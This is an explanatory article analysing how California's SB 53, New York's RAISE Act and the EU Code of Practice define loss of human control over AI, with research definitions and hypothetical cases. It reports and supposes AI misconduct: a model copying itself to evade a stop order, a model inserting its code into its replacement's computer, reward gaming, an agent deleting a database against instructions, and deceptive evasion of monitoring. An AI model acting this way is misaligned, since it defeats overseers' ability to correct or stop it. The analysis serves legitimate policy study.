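# Loss of human control over AI as a harm defined in law

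## The three legal texts and what a definition of harm does in them

Loss of control over an artificial intelligence (AI) system means that humans can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop it. Researchers have discussed the possibility for decades, but legislators took it up only recently. Three texts now include it, in some form, among the harms that developers of the most powerful AI models must guard against. Two are American state statutes, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act). The third is the Safety and Security chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that companies can use to show they comply with the AI Act, a binding EU law.

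Defining a harm in law differs from describing it in a paper because an official may have to apply the legal wording to a recent event. The official may have only days to decide whether the event fits, and little to go on except what the company chose to report.

### From a veto to three state laws

California's legislature made the first attempt in 2024, when it passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have made developers test large models before release, hire an outside auditor every year and keep the means to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and put strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large one, according to the California Governor's Office in *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible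 AI* (2024). In his veto message, quoted by The Hill, he added that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

The vetoed bill, SB 1047, handled loss of control differently from the laws that followed. Its central term was "critical harm", which, in the text reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, serious crimes by a model acting with limited human oversight, and other harms of comparable gravity. The bill did not list loss of human control among these harms, but included it in the definition of a reportable incident. Such incidents included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and the escape of a model's weights (the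 numbers, fixed in training, that determine how it behaves), provided that the event demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. SB 53 later included loss of control in its definition of harm.

After the veto, Newsom turned to a group of academics led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. They published their final report in June 2025, and Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out its recommendations. An analysis for the California State Assembly described the new bill as "Much narrower than its predecessor", with transparency as its main instrument. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi,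 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with many contributors, explains that the law tries first to generate evidence because rules written too early may entrench bad policy, while rules written too late may leave people exposed. To serve that purpose, the law's reporting terms need to cover the events officials would learn from.

New York amended its law to nearly match California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers would amend it, and on 27 March 2026 she signed the rewritten version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the rewrite dropped the ban on deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the requirement for a yearly independent audit and the protection for employees who raised safety concerns. It also replaced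 New York's own term, "critical harm", with California's "catastrophic risk".

In the findings that open SB 53, California's legislature names "loss of control" alongside AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks as a reason for concern. The amended bill on the New York State Senate's site borrows this finding with one small omission, stopping at "catastrophic risks" without giving the examples. A California judge interpreting what the legislature meant by a model evading control therefore has at least a hint that is missing from the matching New York finding.

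Illinois followed when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the duties to publish a safety framework and undergo annual audits begin a year later. Its definitions of harm, as set out in Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), match California's almost word for word. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have together created a de facto national standard. If so, any flaw in California's wording is now a flaw in the national standard, and repairing it would take three legislatures or an act of Congress. Congress might act for a different reason, since Cooley reported in March 2026 that the White House had urged it to override state AI laws altogether.

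### The European code

The EU, by contrast, started with a binding regulation that left the details open. Article 55 of the AI Act obliges providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", to track and report serious incidents, and to keep the models secure. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that it was unclear what they require in practice, and the European Commission released the Code of Practice on 10 July 2025 to clarify this. Its Safety and Security chapter commits a provider to examine four risks in every case: loss of control; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; offensive cyber capability; and harmful manipulation.

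Signing the Code is voluntary, but a signatory gets a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than a company that proves its compliance some other way. By the end of July 2025, Meta had refused to sign, while OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic had voiced support. Providers that don't sign must still comply with the AI Act, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models that break it. CSET expected the Code to show even non-signatories how much rigour the regulator wants. The phrase "loss of control" therefore has indirect force in Europe. Ignoring it breaches a voluntary commitment and probably also makes it harder for a company to argue that it has met a binding duty.

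### Whom the texts cover

All three texts use computing power as a proxy for danger: they count the arithmetical operations that went into training a model.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU Code, Safety and Security chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Statute | Statute | Voluntary code under a binding regulation |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 10 July 2025 (release) |
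| Models | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations, with a link to New York | Above 10^25 operations |
| Companies | All developers of such models, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | As in California, with an exemption for academic research | Providers that sign |

The state laws define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than a set number of operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations falls under the EU's rules for systemic risk but outside both state laws. The state laws count operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as in the original training run, so Cooley warns that a model can cross the threshold after its original training has ended.

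The state laws impose two levels of duties. Every frontier developer, however small, must publish basic facts about a new model and report certain incidents. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. California's law has no such limit, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* suggests that the California law may apply to developers outside the state.

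A frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. If a bank rents such a model to work on its customers' accounts but has not trained one itself, neither state law requires it to assess or report what the model does with those accounts.

Newsom's complaint about small models also applies to SB 53, which kept SB 1047's computing threshold. California's legislature conceded in its findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

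### The jobs of a defined harm

A definition in a statute has effect only through the provisions that refer to it. In SB 53, at least four kinds of provision refer to catastrophic risk, and readers can trace each one in the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

The definition of catastrophic risk determines what a company must look for. A large frontier developer's framework must describe the thresholds the company uses to judge whether a model could pose such a risk, and the company must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using its models internally. The definition also affects what developers must report, since harm resulting from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk" is one of four kinds of critical safety incident they must disclose. Developers can be penalized for materially false statements about catastrophic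 risk. An employee whose work concerns critical safety incidents may tell the Attorney General about a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, and the developer may not retaliate.

In this hypothetical case, the same words serve two of these functions. A large frontier developer uses an unreleased model to maintain its own servers. In a test, when engineers order the model to stop, it sometimes starts a copy of itself on another machine and carries on. SB 53's definition includes a model "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user", so the company has to consider whether this behaviour could lead to a disaster on the scale the law describes, and what would prevent it. Six months later, a copy gets out of the company's network and destroys data worth $1.2 billion at a shipping firm. If the copy evaded control and the definition's other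 conditions hold, the company must also report the incident to California within 15 days.

The first job is a forecast and the second is a finding of fact. Loose wording may do no harm in a forecast and may even help, since it encourages engineers to think broadly about what "evading" could look like. But for a report, someone must decide whether the copy evaded control or followed a badly written maintenance instruction that nobody had cancelled. The clause doesn't specify how to decide, and the company that has to do so would prefer to find that the copy did not evade control.

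California's whistleblower provisions are in a different code, the Labor Code, and restate the definition with "foundation model" in place of "frontier model". An employee of a frontier developer can therefore be protected when she raises concerns about a model too small to trigger a report. She needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists. New York's law does not use the definition in this way, because the rewrite removed its whistleblower section.

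Neither California's nor New York's current law bars the release of a model because of the risk that it will cause the defined harm. SB 1047 would have barred release if a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the first RAISE Act had a similar ban. The current laws also don't penalize a developer for the catastrophe itself. If a model causes a billion dollars in property damage, its developer has not violated SB 53 as long as it published an honest framework, followed it and reported on time, although it may well face claims under other laws. The European Code is closer to the older approach. According to CSET, a provider sets its own levels of acceptable risk in advance and is supposed to release the model only once every systemic risk, including loss of control, falls within them.

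### Agents and models

The model in the constructed case was working as an AI agent, meaning it was connected to tools and set to pursue a goal over many steps with little or no human direction. A model alone only turns an input into an output, such as a question into an answer. A programmer makes it an agent by running it in a loop. Software passes the model's output to a tool, such as a web browser, a command line or an email account, then feeds the result back and prompts the model for the next step, until the task is finished or something interrupts it.

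A model's weights are a file, so a company can run one model as a thousand agents at once, each with its own instructions, working memory and tools. The agents can exchange messages, split up a job or undo each other's work. They can also do all of this with agents that run on another company's model.

The state laws define an AI model but not an agent, and their definition of catastrophic risk depends on an incident "involving a frontier model doing" one of the listed things. It is not obvious whether "a frontier model" means the file, one run of the file, or all its runs together. SB 1047's term "covered model derivative" expressly included an unmodified copy of a model and a copy combined with other software, but SB 53 has no such term. Perhaps its drafters thought it plain that a copy of a model is still the model. That reading is sensible for a single stray copy but fits less well when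 many copies are running at once.

### Three tests for a definition

A definition of harm can fail because it is not operable, not measurable or not enforceable. It is operable if officials and courts can apply its words to a set of facts and reach an answer they can defend. It is measurable if someone can gather the facts that settle the answer. It is enforceable if a breach has consequences. A speed limit of 65 miles an hour on a patrolled road meets all three conditions. Without radar guns, drivers would still know what the limit means, but nobody could prove that they broke it. If the police had radar guns but there were no fines, they could prove violations but the limit would not be enforceable.

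California's legislature asked similar questions about one part of SB 53. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It must consider how simple it is to determine whether the law covers a company or model, and whether outsiders could verify the result. The first consideration is close to the operability test and the second to measurability. The Department does not have to review the definition of catastrophic risk.

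## What losing control of an AI system means

If a statute doesn't define "loss of control", an official will probably look at how specialists use the phrase, and they use it in several ways. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, found no common definition in AI research or in older safety-critical industries. In aviation, the phrase can mean that an aircraft has left its intended flight path. In the nuclear industry, it can mean a runaway chain reaction or a lost radioactive source.

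### Three research definitions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by a large group of experts, defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems coming to "operate outside of anyone's control", where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition required instead that there be "no clear path to regaining control". Suppose copies of a model are running in a cloud company's data centres, outside anyone's control, and the company can remove them only by shutting down a whole region for a week. The company has a clear but extremely costly way to regain control, so the case fits the new wording better than the old.

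*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), written for emergency planners and published by the research institute RAND, defines loss of control as a situation in which human oversight "fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The definition includes consequences but does not require that control be hard to regain. The researchers found no clear threshold at which such an incident should trigger an emergency response, and they urged governments and developers to agree on a shared definition and on criteria for detection.

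Stix and colleagues treat loss of control as a matter of degree. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to estimate their economic damage. They drew three grades from these. "Deviation" covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but are easy to contain, which they do not count as loss of control. "Bounded" loss of control means great damage that people can still contain, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is total and permanent, as in human extinction. Eight of the 12 scenarios were Bounded and four were Strict.

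The line between Deviation and Bounded loss is about $1.4 billion. In 2011, US officials used $1 billion, before adjusting for inflation, as the threshold for treating a cyberattack on data as a national-level event. Their threshold for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure was only $100 million, so one could argue for a much lower line. The scheme has two axes, severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt), but Stix and colleagues estimated both from the same dollar figure. They thought this acceptable for their 12 scenarios, though it means the graph cannot distinguish a costly event that stops at once from a cheap one that nobody can stop.

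This difference affects which cases count as loss of control. The idle copies in the data centres have so far damaged nothing. An agent at a payments company, by contrast, might keep rewriting account balances after its operators order it to stop, and cause $2 billion in losses before they cut off its access within the hour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* definition covers the idle copies but not the payments agent, because the company regained control quickly and cheaply. RAND's definition fits the payments agent better, because the idle copies have had no consequences yet. On the Apollo scale, the payments agent exceeds the dollar threshold even though its operators contained it easily, and the grade of the idle copies depends on whether the cost of the shutdown is counted.

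### Acts, states and the people who lose control

A system can evade a restriction while people keep control of it. An agent told to stay off the internet might get around the filter, but an engineer might notice and end the process a minute later. People can also lose control of a system that has evaded nothing, for instance when the only employee with the shutdown credentials has left and can't be reached. Researchers and legislators have based definitions of loss of control both on acts, such as the evasion, and on states of affairs, such as the one the missing credentials create.

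A US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, quoted by Stix and colleagues, defines loss of control mostly through acts, such as behaving contrary to instructions, deviating from rules, or subverting oversight or shutdown. California's evasion clause also names an act, whereas the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a state of affairs. Acts are easier to report because they happen at a particular time and may leave a trace in a log, but a great many are trivial. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public sources, concedes that a chatbot getting round a guardrail is technically a loss-of-control event. A policy practitioner interviewed for the paper called the term "poorly defined to date".

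How long the loss lasts also matters. If a model in a test keeps running for twenty minutes after the stop command, until someone cuts the power, the loss is temporary. If copies of it are running in nine countries on machines whose owners are unknown, the loss may be lasting. The two cases can look the same in the first hour, so anyone applying a definition based on lasting loss has to predict how hard recovery will be.

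*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the strict definition so that emergency planners can concentrate on catastrophes, which it sorts by whether recovery is extremely costly or impossible. A regulator who wants to learn from near misses needs a broader scheme, such as the warning levels in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*. The levels start at 0, for normal operation. Level 1 covers signs that appear only in research or controlled tests, and level 2 includes isolated incidents in systems already in use.

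Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, object that most writers define the loss without first defining control. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A party in control must be able to revise those goals, and needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and subsystems whose goals fit the overall one. Control in this sense always belongs to a particular party, and one party can lose it while another keeps or gains it.

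If a thief steals a model's weights, the developer loses control of that copy and the thief gains it. If a developer's update overrides a customer's instructions, the customer loses control but the developer still has it. Society can also lose control while developers and customers are both satisfied. Suppose every grocer in a region uses an agent to order stock, and each agent does what its owner wants, but the shelves still empty because nobody can correct the combined result. The residents have then lost control of their food supply.

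Chin and colleagues accept that, on their definition, the potential for loss of control has existed for a long time. This breadth makes the definition useful for diagnosis but far too wide for a reporting duty. It would cover even a scheduling program that regularly books the wrong room, because the program's owner loses a little control.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control without any machine seizing power. Economies, states and cultures, it argues, serve people tolerably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people's work. Pay for labour makes up about 60% of US economic output. If AI replaces that labour, workers lose income and the influence they had as consumers and through strikes. A government funded by taxes on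 AI profits has less reason to keep its citizens content than one funded by taxes on their wages.

Each step toward losing control can be sensible for whoever takes it. A firm hands decisions to AI because its competitors do and it would lose business if it refused. People also can't count on one part of society to rescue another, because companies that grow rich on AI can use the money to influence the laws that might have restrained them.

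Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous while their share of economic influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario shows a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Its feedback loops all reinforce the danger, and none resembles the political mobilisation and conflict that major technologies tend to provoke. Kulveit and colleagues do address why people wouldn't notice and resist, arguing that pressure on each system weakens the others. Their argument explains how resistance could fail but doesn't establish that it would. Jedlička's historical analogies, which he calls mainly heuristic, can't establish that resistance would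 succeed.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, guesses that gradual disempowerment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with what people intend. It also suggests that society might be able to deal with the problems as they emerge. Its more basic objection is that handing decisions to an aligned AI might be a very good outcome, since humans are often selfish and incompetent.

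Most of these objections concern how likely or how bad the scenario is. But even if Kulveit and colleagues are right, legislators may have no event to regulate. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a risk with no single agent behind it and no single defining event. Without such an event, a duty to report an incident within 15 days has no starting date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this kind of loss "passive" and covers only the active kind in its chapter on loss of control. Stix and colleagues exclude disempowerment as too uncertain.

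Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, propose that organisations track how many of those who can settle a decision are still human, and test whether they could restore human decision-making if they had to. These checks do not depend on an event occurring. A regulator could ask a ministry or a hospital for such a test, but the state laws described above would not apply to either, because neither is a frontier developer.

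### Malfunction, misuse and delegation

Stix and colleagues discuss two real failures that many people would call loss of control. An AI coding system wiped a company's entire production database after its user told it to make no changes. OpenAI's agent Operator bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Stix and colleagues class both as Deviation because the agents were simple to stop, although they admit that both would count as loss of control under a literal reading of the EU's phrase about "reliably" directing a model. A malfunction can still lead to a real loss of control, and they expect some to occur even if researchers solve alignment. The classification therefore depends less on the cause than on whether an order to stop still works.

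Misuse usually involves an AI system that obeys its user too readily. A criminal who directs an agent to break into a hospital's network controls the agent, and the hospital's complaint is against the criminal. Misuse and loss of control overlap when a person sets out to put an AI system beyond control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions malice as a motive for doing this, along with the belief that reducing human control is desirable. Someone who releases a self-copying agent and then finds that she can't recall it has both misused the system and lost control of it.

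Delegation is harder to distinguish from loss of control, because one can turn into the other without anybody deciding that it should. Suppose the trustees of a pension fund let an agent rebalance their investments every day. They can reverse this decision as long as someone on the staff still knows how to do the work. Five years and three rounds of redundancies later, they can still switch the agent off, but nobody dares to because no one left on the staff knows how to replace it. Some early evidence suggests that such skills fade. In a study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower three months after AI support was introduced. One study of one skill cannot show that the decline is permanent, but it suggests that a right to take back a decision may be less useful in practice than it appears.

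### A harm or a cause of harm

Suppose a copy of a model runs unnoticed on a university's spare server, does sums until the university scraps the machine, and damages nothing. It is hard to say who is harmed. Cases like this favour the view that loss of control is only a cause of harm, which is also the view that best fits RAND's definition. In some cases, more control would even be worse. Chin and colleagues cite Nyholm's argument that self-control is usually good but control over others, as in slavery, is not, so some forms of control over AI may not be good either. If that is right, or if the Alignment Forum contributor is right about handing decisions to aligned AI, losing control is bad only when its results are bad.

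The argument that loss of control is a harm in itself rests on the value of agency, which Benjamin Boudreaux describes in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) as the capacity that lets people set and pursue everything else they value. Kulveit and colleagues count relative disempowerment as an enormous loss even if living standards never fall, because humanity could no longer direct resources to ends of its own choosing. Similarly, an adult whom a court wrongly places under guardianship loses something even if her guardian pays the bills on time and picks better doctors than she would have. This argument is persuasive when a society loses control over its future, but much less so when a developer loses track of one copy of an AI system for an afternoon.

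Legislators can protect human control of AI without settling this question, because losing control endangers people even if no one is hurt. Drunk driving is likewise an offence even if the driver gets home safely.

Older law offers two models. At common law, a landowner can sue a trespasser without showing any damage, while someone who sues for negligence has to prove harm. If a statute protected control the way trespass law protects land, officials could step in as soon as a copy of the system left the developer's network. If it followed negligence law, the developer might still have to plan against an escape, as the state laws require for catastrophic risk, but officials could not act on the escape itself until it had contributed to injury or damage. By then, regaining control may be impossible.

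One advantage of waiting for damage is that it filters out trivial cases. If a chatbot's lapse has no consequences, nobody needs to decide whether it was a loss of control. A statute that protects control as such lacks this filter, so its definition has to specify whose control counts and how long or how serious the loss must be. Stix and colleagues worry that loose definitions will encourage false alarms, and a duty to report every chatbot that failed to follow an instruction would overwhelm the office that receives the reports.

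## How California and New York define catastrophic risk

SB 53 screens out trivial lapses of control by setting a very high minimum for the harm. Section 22757.11(c) of California's Business and Professions Code, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, defines catastrophic risk in one long sentence. A risk must meet all of these conditions:

1. It is "foreseeable and material".
2. It comes from a frontier developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model.
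3. That activity will "materially contribute" to the harm.
4. The harm passes one of two thresholds: more than 50 people die or suffer serious injuries, or lost and damaged property comes to over $1 billion.
5. The harm arises from "a single incident".
6. In that incident, a frontier model does at least one of three things. It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight. Or it evades "the control of its frontier developer or user".

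Three exclusions follow, and a separate section, 22757.16, keeps falls in the value of equity out of the damage total.

### What each condition requires

SB 53 doesn't define "foreseeable" or "material", and it sets no minimum probability. Suppose a company's engineers estimate a one in 10,000 chance each year that a model will escape and kill 2,000 people. That is an expected 0.2 deaths a year, fewer than many ordinary products cause, but many people would still call the risk material. The law leaves the judgement largely to the company, whose frontier AI framework must describe the thresholds it uses.

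The requirement that a risk be "foreseeable" is awkward to apply after a disaster. Harm counts as the materialization of a catastrophic risk only if the risk was foreseeable, so a company could argue that the harm doesn't count because nobody could have predicted what its model did. Yet officials would probably most want to hear about the failures that surprised everyone.

The list of activities is broad. To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, except when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. "Use" covers a company running the model for itself, and "storage" covers keeping weights that nobody is running. The definition of catastrophic risk can therefore cover a model that escapes from a laboratory before release.

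"Property" means tangible or intangible property, so destroyed data and stolen money can both count. Revenue lost while a business's systems are down is harder to classify, because the business may have lost only the chance to earn it. Company shares are also intangible property, so the legislature needed a separate rule to exclude their lost value. Without that rule, a fall in a large company's share price after an embarrassing incident could have been enough to pass the $1 billion threshold.

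An earlier draft of California's bill had a looser single-incident requirement. As described in MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, the draft set the casualty threshold at more than 100 people but applied it to "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The final text lowered the threshold to more than 50 people and removed "scheme, or course of conduct". That removal could matter a great deal when many AI agents each do a little damage.

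### Why evasion alone is not enough

The harm must meet the casualty or damage threshold and arise from at least one of the three kinds of conduct. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for a hearing two days before the legislative session closed, reads the bill this way. It describes the casualties and damage, then adds that "Such harm must arise from a single incident" in which a model does one of the three things.

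Some published summaries misstate the definition. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists mass casualties or damage, weapons assistance, unsupervised crime and evasion of control as four separate ways to create a catastrophic risk. On that reading, a model that evaded its developer's monitoring for ten minutes and harmed nobody would create a catastrophic risk. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by an advocacy group, omits the thresholds and describes catastrophic risks as weapons attacks, autonomous crime and loss of control. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* combines the thresholds with the conduct, but says the model's development or use must "result in" the harm, which is a stricter link than material contribution.

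People outside compliance departments who have read only the mistaken summaries could also believe that California's law covers loss of control in itself, when the law covers it only as a cause of disaster.

In a hypothetical case that combines these conditions, a water company uses a frontier model to run its treatment plants. The company's operators order the model to hand over the controls, but it moves to a backup server and keeps adjusting the chemicals. The developer had foreseen this kind of failure, and its decision to deploy the model materially contributed to the harm.

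| Does the model evade control? | People killed or seriously injured | Property damage | Fall in share value | Within the definition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 50 | $940 million | None | No |
| Yes | 51 | $20 million | None | Yes |
| Yes | 12 | $1.1 billion | None | Yes |
| Yes | 12 | $940 million | $3 billion | No |
| No, it follows a mistaken instruction | 300 | $2 billion | None | No |

In the top row, the harm falls just short of both thresholds, and the law provides no way to combine casualties with dollar losses. The casualty column counts deaths and serious injuries together, which is the natural reading of "the death of, or serious injury to, more than fifty people", though a defendant might argue that the law requires at least 51 of one or the other. The law doesn't define "serious injury", so a company might also dispute whether a fifty-first person who spent one night in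 hospital counts.

The bottom row is the most troubling because it shows that a model can follow its instructions and still make an enormous mistake that the definition doesn't cover. Three hundred people are dead or badly hurt, but the model didn't disobey anyone or help to make a weapon, and poisoning people by mistake is neither a cyberattack nor murder.

The same row shows how the evasion clause could cover harms that the clause on crimes misses. Murder requires a guilty state of mind, which is hard to attribute to a model, so accidental deaths will rarely satisfy the clause on crimes. The evasion clause requires neither a crime nor the absence of humans, so it could still apply if the water company's operators were watching the whole time and the model ignored them.

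### Evading what, and whose control?

SB 53 does not define "evading", "control" or "user". In ordinary English, to evade something is to escape or avoid it, usually on purpose. The clause does not require purpose, but a court that did would need evidence of what the model was trying to do. The rest of the act suggests that evasion need not involve deception. In the full text that AGORA reproduces, the legislature required developers to report certain cases in which a model uses "deceptive techniques" to "subvert the controls or monitoring", but it did not mention deception in the evasion clause.

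The act uses other phrases for related ideas. Reportable incidents include "loss of control of a frontier model" that causes death or bodily injury. A large developer's framework must also cover the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" when the company uses it internally. Courts tend to assume that different words in a statute have different meanings, but the drafters must have thought that circumventing oversight could lead to catastrophic risk, since the act treats it as a source of that risk.

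A model that carries on after an order to stop has evaded control on almost any reading. It is less clear whether a model can evade control without disobeying an instruction. For example, a model that nobody told to stay on one server might copy itself to another because the extra computing power helps it finish a task. Its operators may then no longer know where it is or be able to switch it off.

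Under the heading of loss of control, the committee's analysis describes a program that Dario Amodei, later the head of the AI company Anthropic, was teaching to play a boat-racing game. The program learned to drive in circles and hit other boats because this scored more points than winning. Apart from malfunctions, the analysis also describes systems that have shown some ability to evade human oversight. In one experiment, a model that was due for replacement inserted its own code into the computer meant for the new version.

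This division suggests that a model evades control only when it defeats a limit its overseers have set or would obviously expect, and that pursuing a badly chosen goal isn't enough. The model that copies itself to a second server would probably meet that test even if no one had explicitly forbidden the copying, while the boat-racing program would not. A committee analysis isn't law, and a court could give it little weight.

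Flawed safeguards also make it harder to decide whether a model evaded control. Developers often test a model in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep it away from outside systems. If an engineer leaves a connection open by mistake and the model uses it to reach the internet, one could say that the model evaded control because it left the place where the developer meant to keep it. But one could also argue that the developer never had control for the model to evade.

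There is good reason to read "control" as the developer's authority over the model, whether or not its technical barriers work. If control meant working barriers, the developer with the worst sandbox would perversely have the least to report, because its models would have so little to get around. Reading control as authority does turn many minor errors into evasions, in a sense, such as sending an email the developer would have disapproved of. The casualty and damage thresholds limit this problem, because such errors will hardly ever cause enough harm to meet them.

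The word "or" in "its frontier developer or user" can be read in two ways. Suppose a customer persuades a model to switch off the developer's monitoring, and the model then does exactly what the customer wants. The developer has lost control of the model, but the user has not. If evading either party's control is enough, the clause covers this case. But after a verb like "evade", "or" can also mean that both are evaded, as a child who has escaped the notice of parents or teachers has usually escaped both. On that reading, the clause covers only a model that neither the developer nor the user controls, which excludes the model in this example.

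The broader reading, which counts evasion of either the developer or the user, fits a safety law better because a developer's safeguards exist partly to restrain users. But it might also cover refusals that developers train into their models, since a refusal defeats the user's control. Suppose an operator orders a model to vent gas from an overheating tank. The model refuses because the developer has told it never to release toxic gas, and the tank explodes and kills 60 people. A court that adopted the broader reading would have to decide whether a model evades control when it obeys its developer by refusing its user.

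It is also unclear who the user is. In the water company's case, it could be the company that pays for the model or the operator at the screen, and they may want different things. A thief who runs stolen weights also uses the model. But theft alone doesn't seem to fit the clause, because the clause concerns what the model does, and in a theft the thief, not the model, evades control.

SB 53 directs courts to construe it liberally "to effectuate its purposes". This rule favours the broad reading where the text allows one, but a company can't use it to determine in advance whether an open connection in a sandbox counts as control.

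### What the exclusions remove

The definition excludes risks from information that a model outputs if the same information is publicly accessible elsewhere in much the same form. The other source must be something "other than a foundation model", so a developer can't rely on the output of a rival's chatbot. This exclusion mainly narrows the clause on weapons and has little effect on evasion, which concerns what a model does.

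The text also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. If a federal agency lawfully uses a model to manage supplies and the model evades the agency's control, the text supports treating the resulting danger either as a risk from the agency's activity or as a risk from the model's conduct.

The remaining exclusion covers harm caused by a frontier model "in combination with other software", as in any AI agent, provided that the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The main definition already requires a material contribution, so the exclusion may do little more than reassure developers whose models are used in other companies' products. Three trade groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, had asked the legislature to go further. Their letter, quoted in the committee's analysis, asked it to make clear that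 a developer isn't responsible for models that unaffiliated companies have substantially modified. The act doesn't contain such a rule.

### The whistleblower version

The Labor Code's definition for whistleblowers uses the term "foundation model" throughout but keeps the evasion clause and the casualty and damage thresholds. An employee who reports concerns about a smaller model therefore needs reasonable cause to believe that it could contribute to harm on the same scale as that required for a frontier model.

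The different term in the Labor Code might be left over from an earlier version of the bill. Late amendments removed foundation models below the computing threshold, and the drafters may have forgotten to update the Labor Code provisions. But the title of the Labor Code chapter refers to "Catastrophic Risks in AI Foundation Models", which suggests the wording is deliberate. A broader rule for employees would also make sense, because a worrying result in a small model may be the first sign of trouble in the next large one.

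Late amendments also removed the protection for contractors, and an employee is protected only if she reports a danger to "public health or safety" or a violation of the act itself. Suppose she learns that a model might evade control and destroy $3 billion in financial records without hurting anyone. This would fit the definition of catastrophic risk, but she may struggle to describe it as a danger to public health or safety.

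### New York's text and a disagreement between law firms

Lawyers' summaries of New York's definition differ on the evasion clause. Wiley's April alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), reports that the clause covers a model that evades control "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Pozza, Scott and White (2026), three lawyers at the firm, kept this wording when *The Computer & Internet Lawyer* reprinted the text that summer. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, however, describes the two states' definitions as the same.

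The statute's text shows that Morrison Foerster is correct. In the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), the whole clause is "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The words that Wiley added appear instead in the definition of a critical safety incident, where they limit the duty to report a deceptive model. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, arranges the text the same way.

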